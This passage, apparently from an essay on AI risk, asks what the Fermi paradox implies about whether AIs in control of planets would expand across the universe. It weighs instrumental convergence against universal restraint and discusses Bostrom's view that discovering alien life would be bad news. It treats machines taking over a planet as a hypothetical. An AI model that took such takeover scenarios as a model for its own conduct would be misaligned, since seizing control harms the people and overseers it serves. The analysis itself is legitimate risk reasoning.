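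Defenders of instrumental convergence hold that very different minds would reach the same conclusions about resources, so they can't dismiss the idea that such minds might converge on staying at home. But their own view requires much less agreement, because the minds that expand could fill the sky even if many others stayed at home. Restraint would therefore have to be almost universal to leave the sky untouched.

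Like the argument from selection, this does not make any particular AI likely to expand, because rare exceptions could fill the sky. The objection shows only that AIs in control of planets are unlikely to be both common and universally restrained. The simplest alternative is that such AIs are very rare, in which case the empty sky gives almost no evidence about what an AI would do here.

If astronomers found that life had begun independently on Mars, or saw signs of it on many planets around other stars, the rarity of life would be a weaker explanation for why we see no other civilizations. Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped such searches would find nothing, because finding life would make it more likely that the filter lies ahead of us. For forecasts about AI, the bad news would be more limited. The discovery would raise the chance that civilizations usually destroy themselves before they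 can expand, perhaps with the help of AI, but also the chance that machines that take over a planet usually leave the rest of the universe alone.
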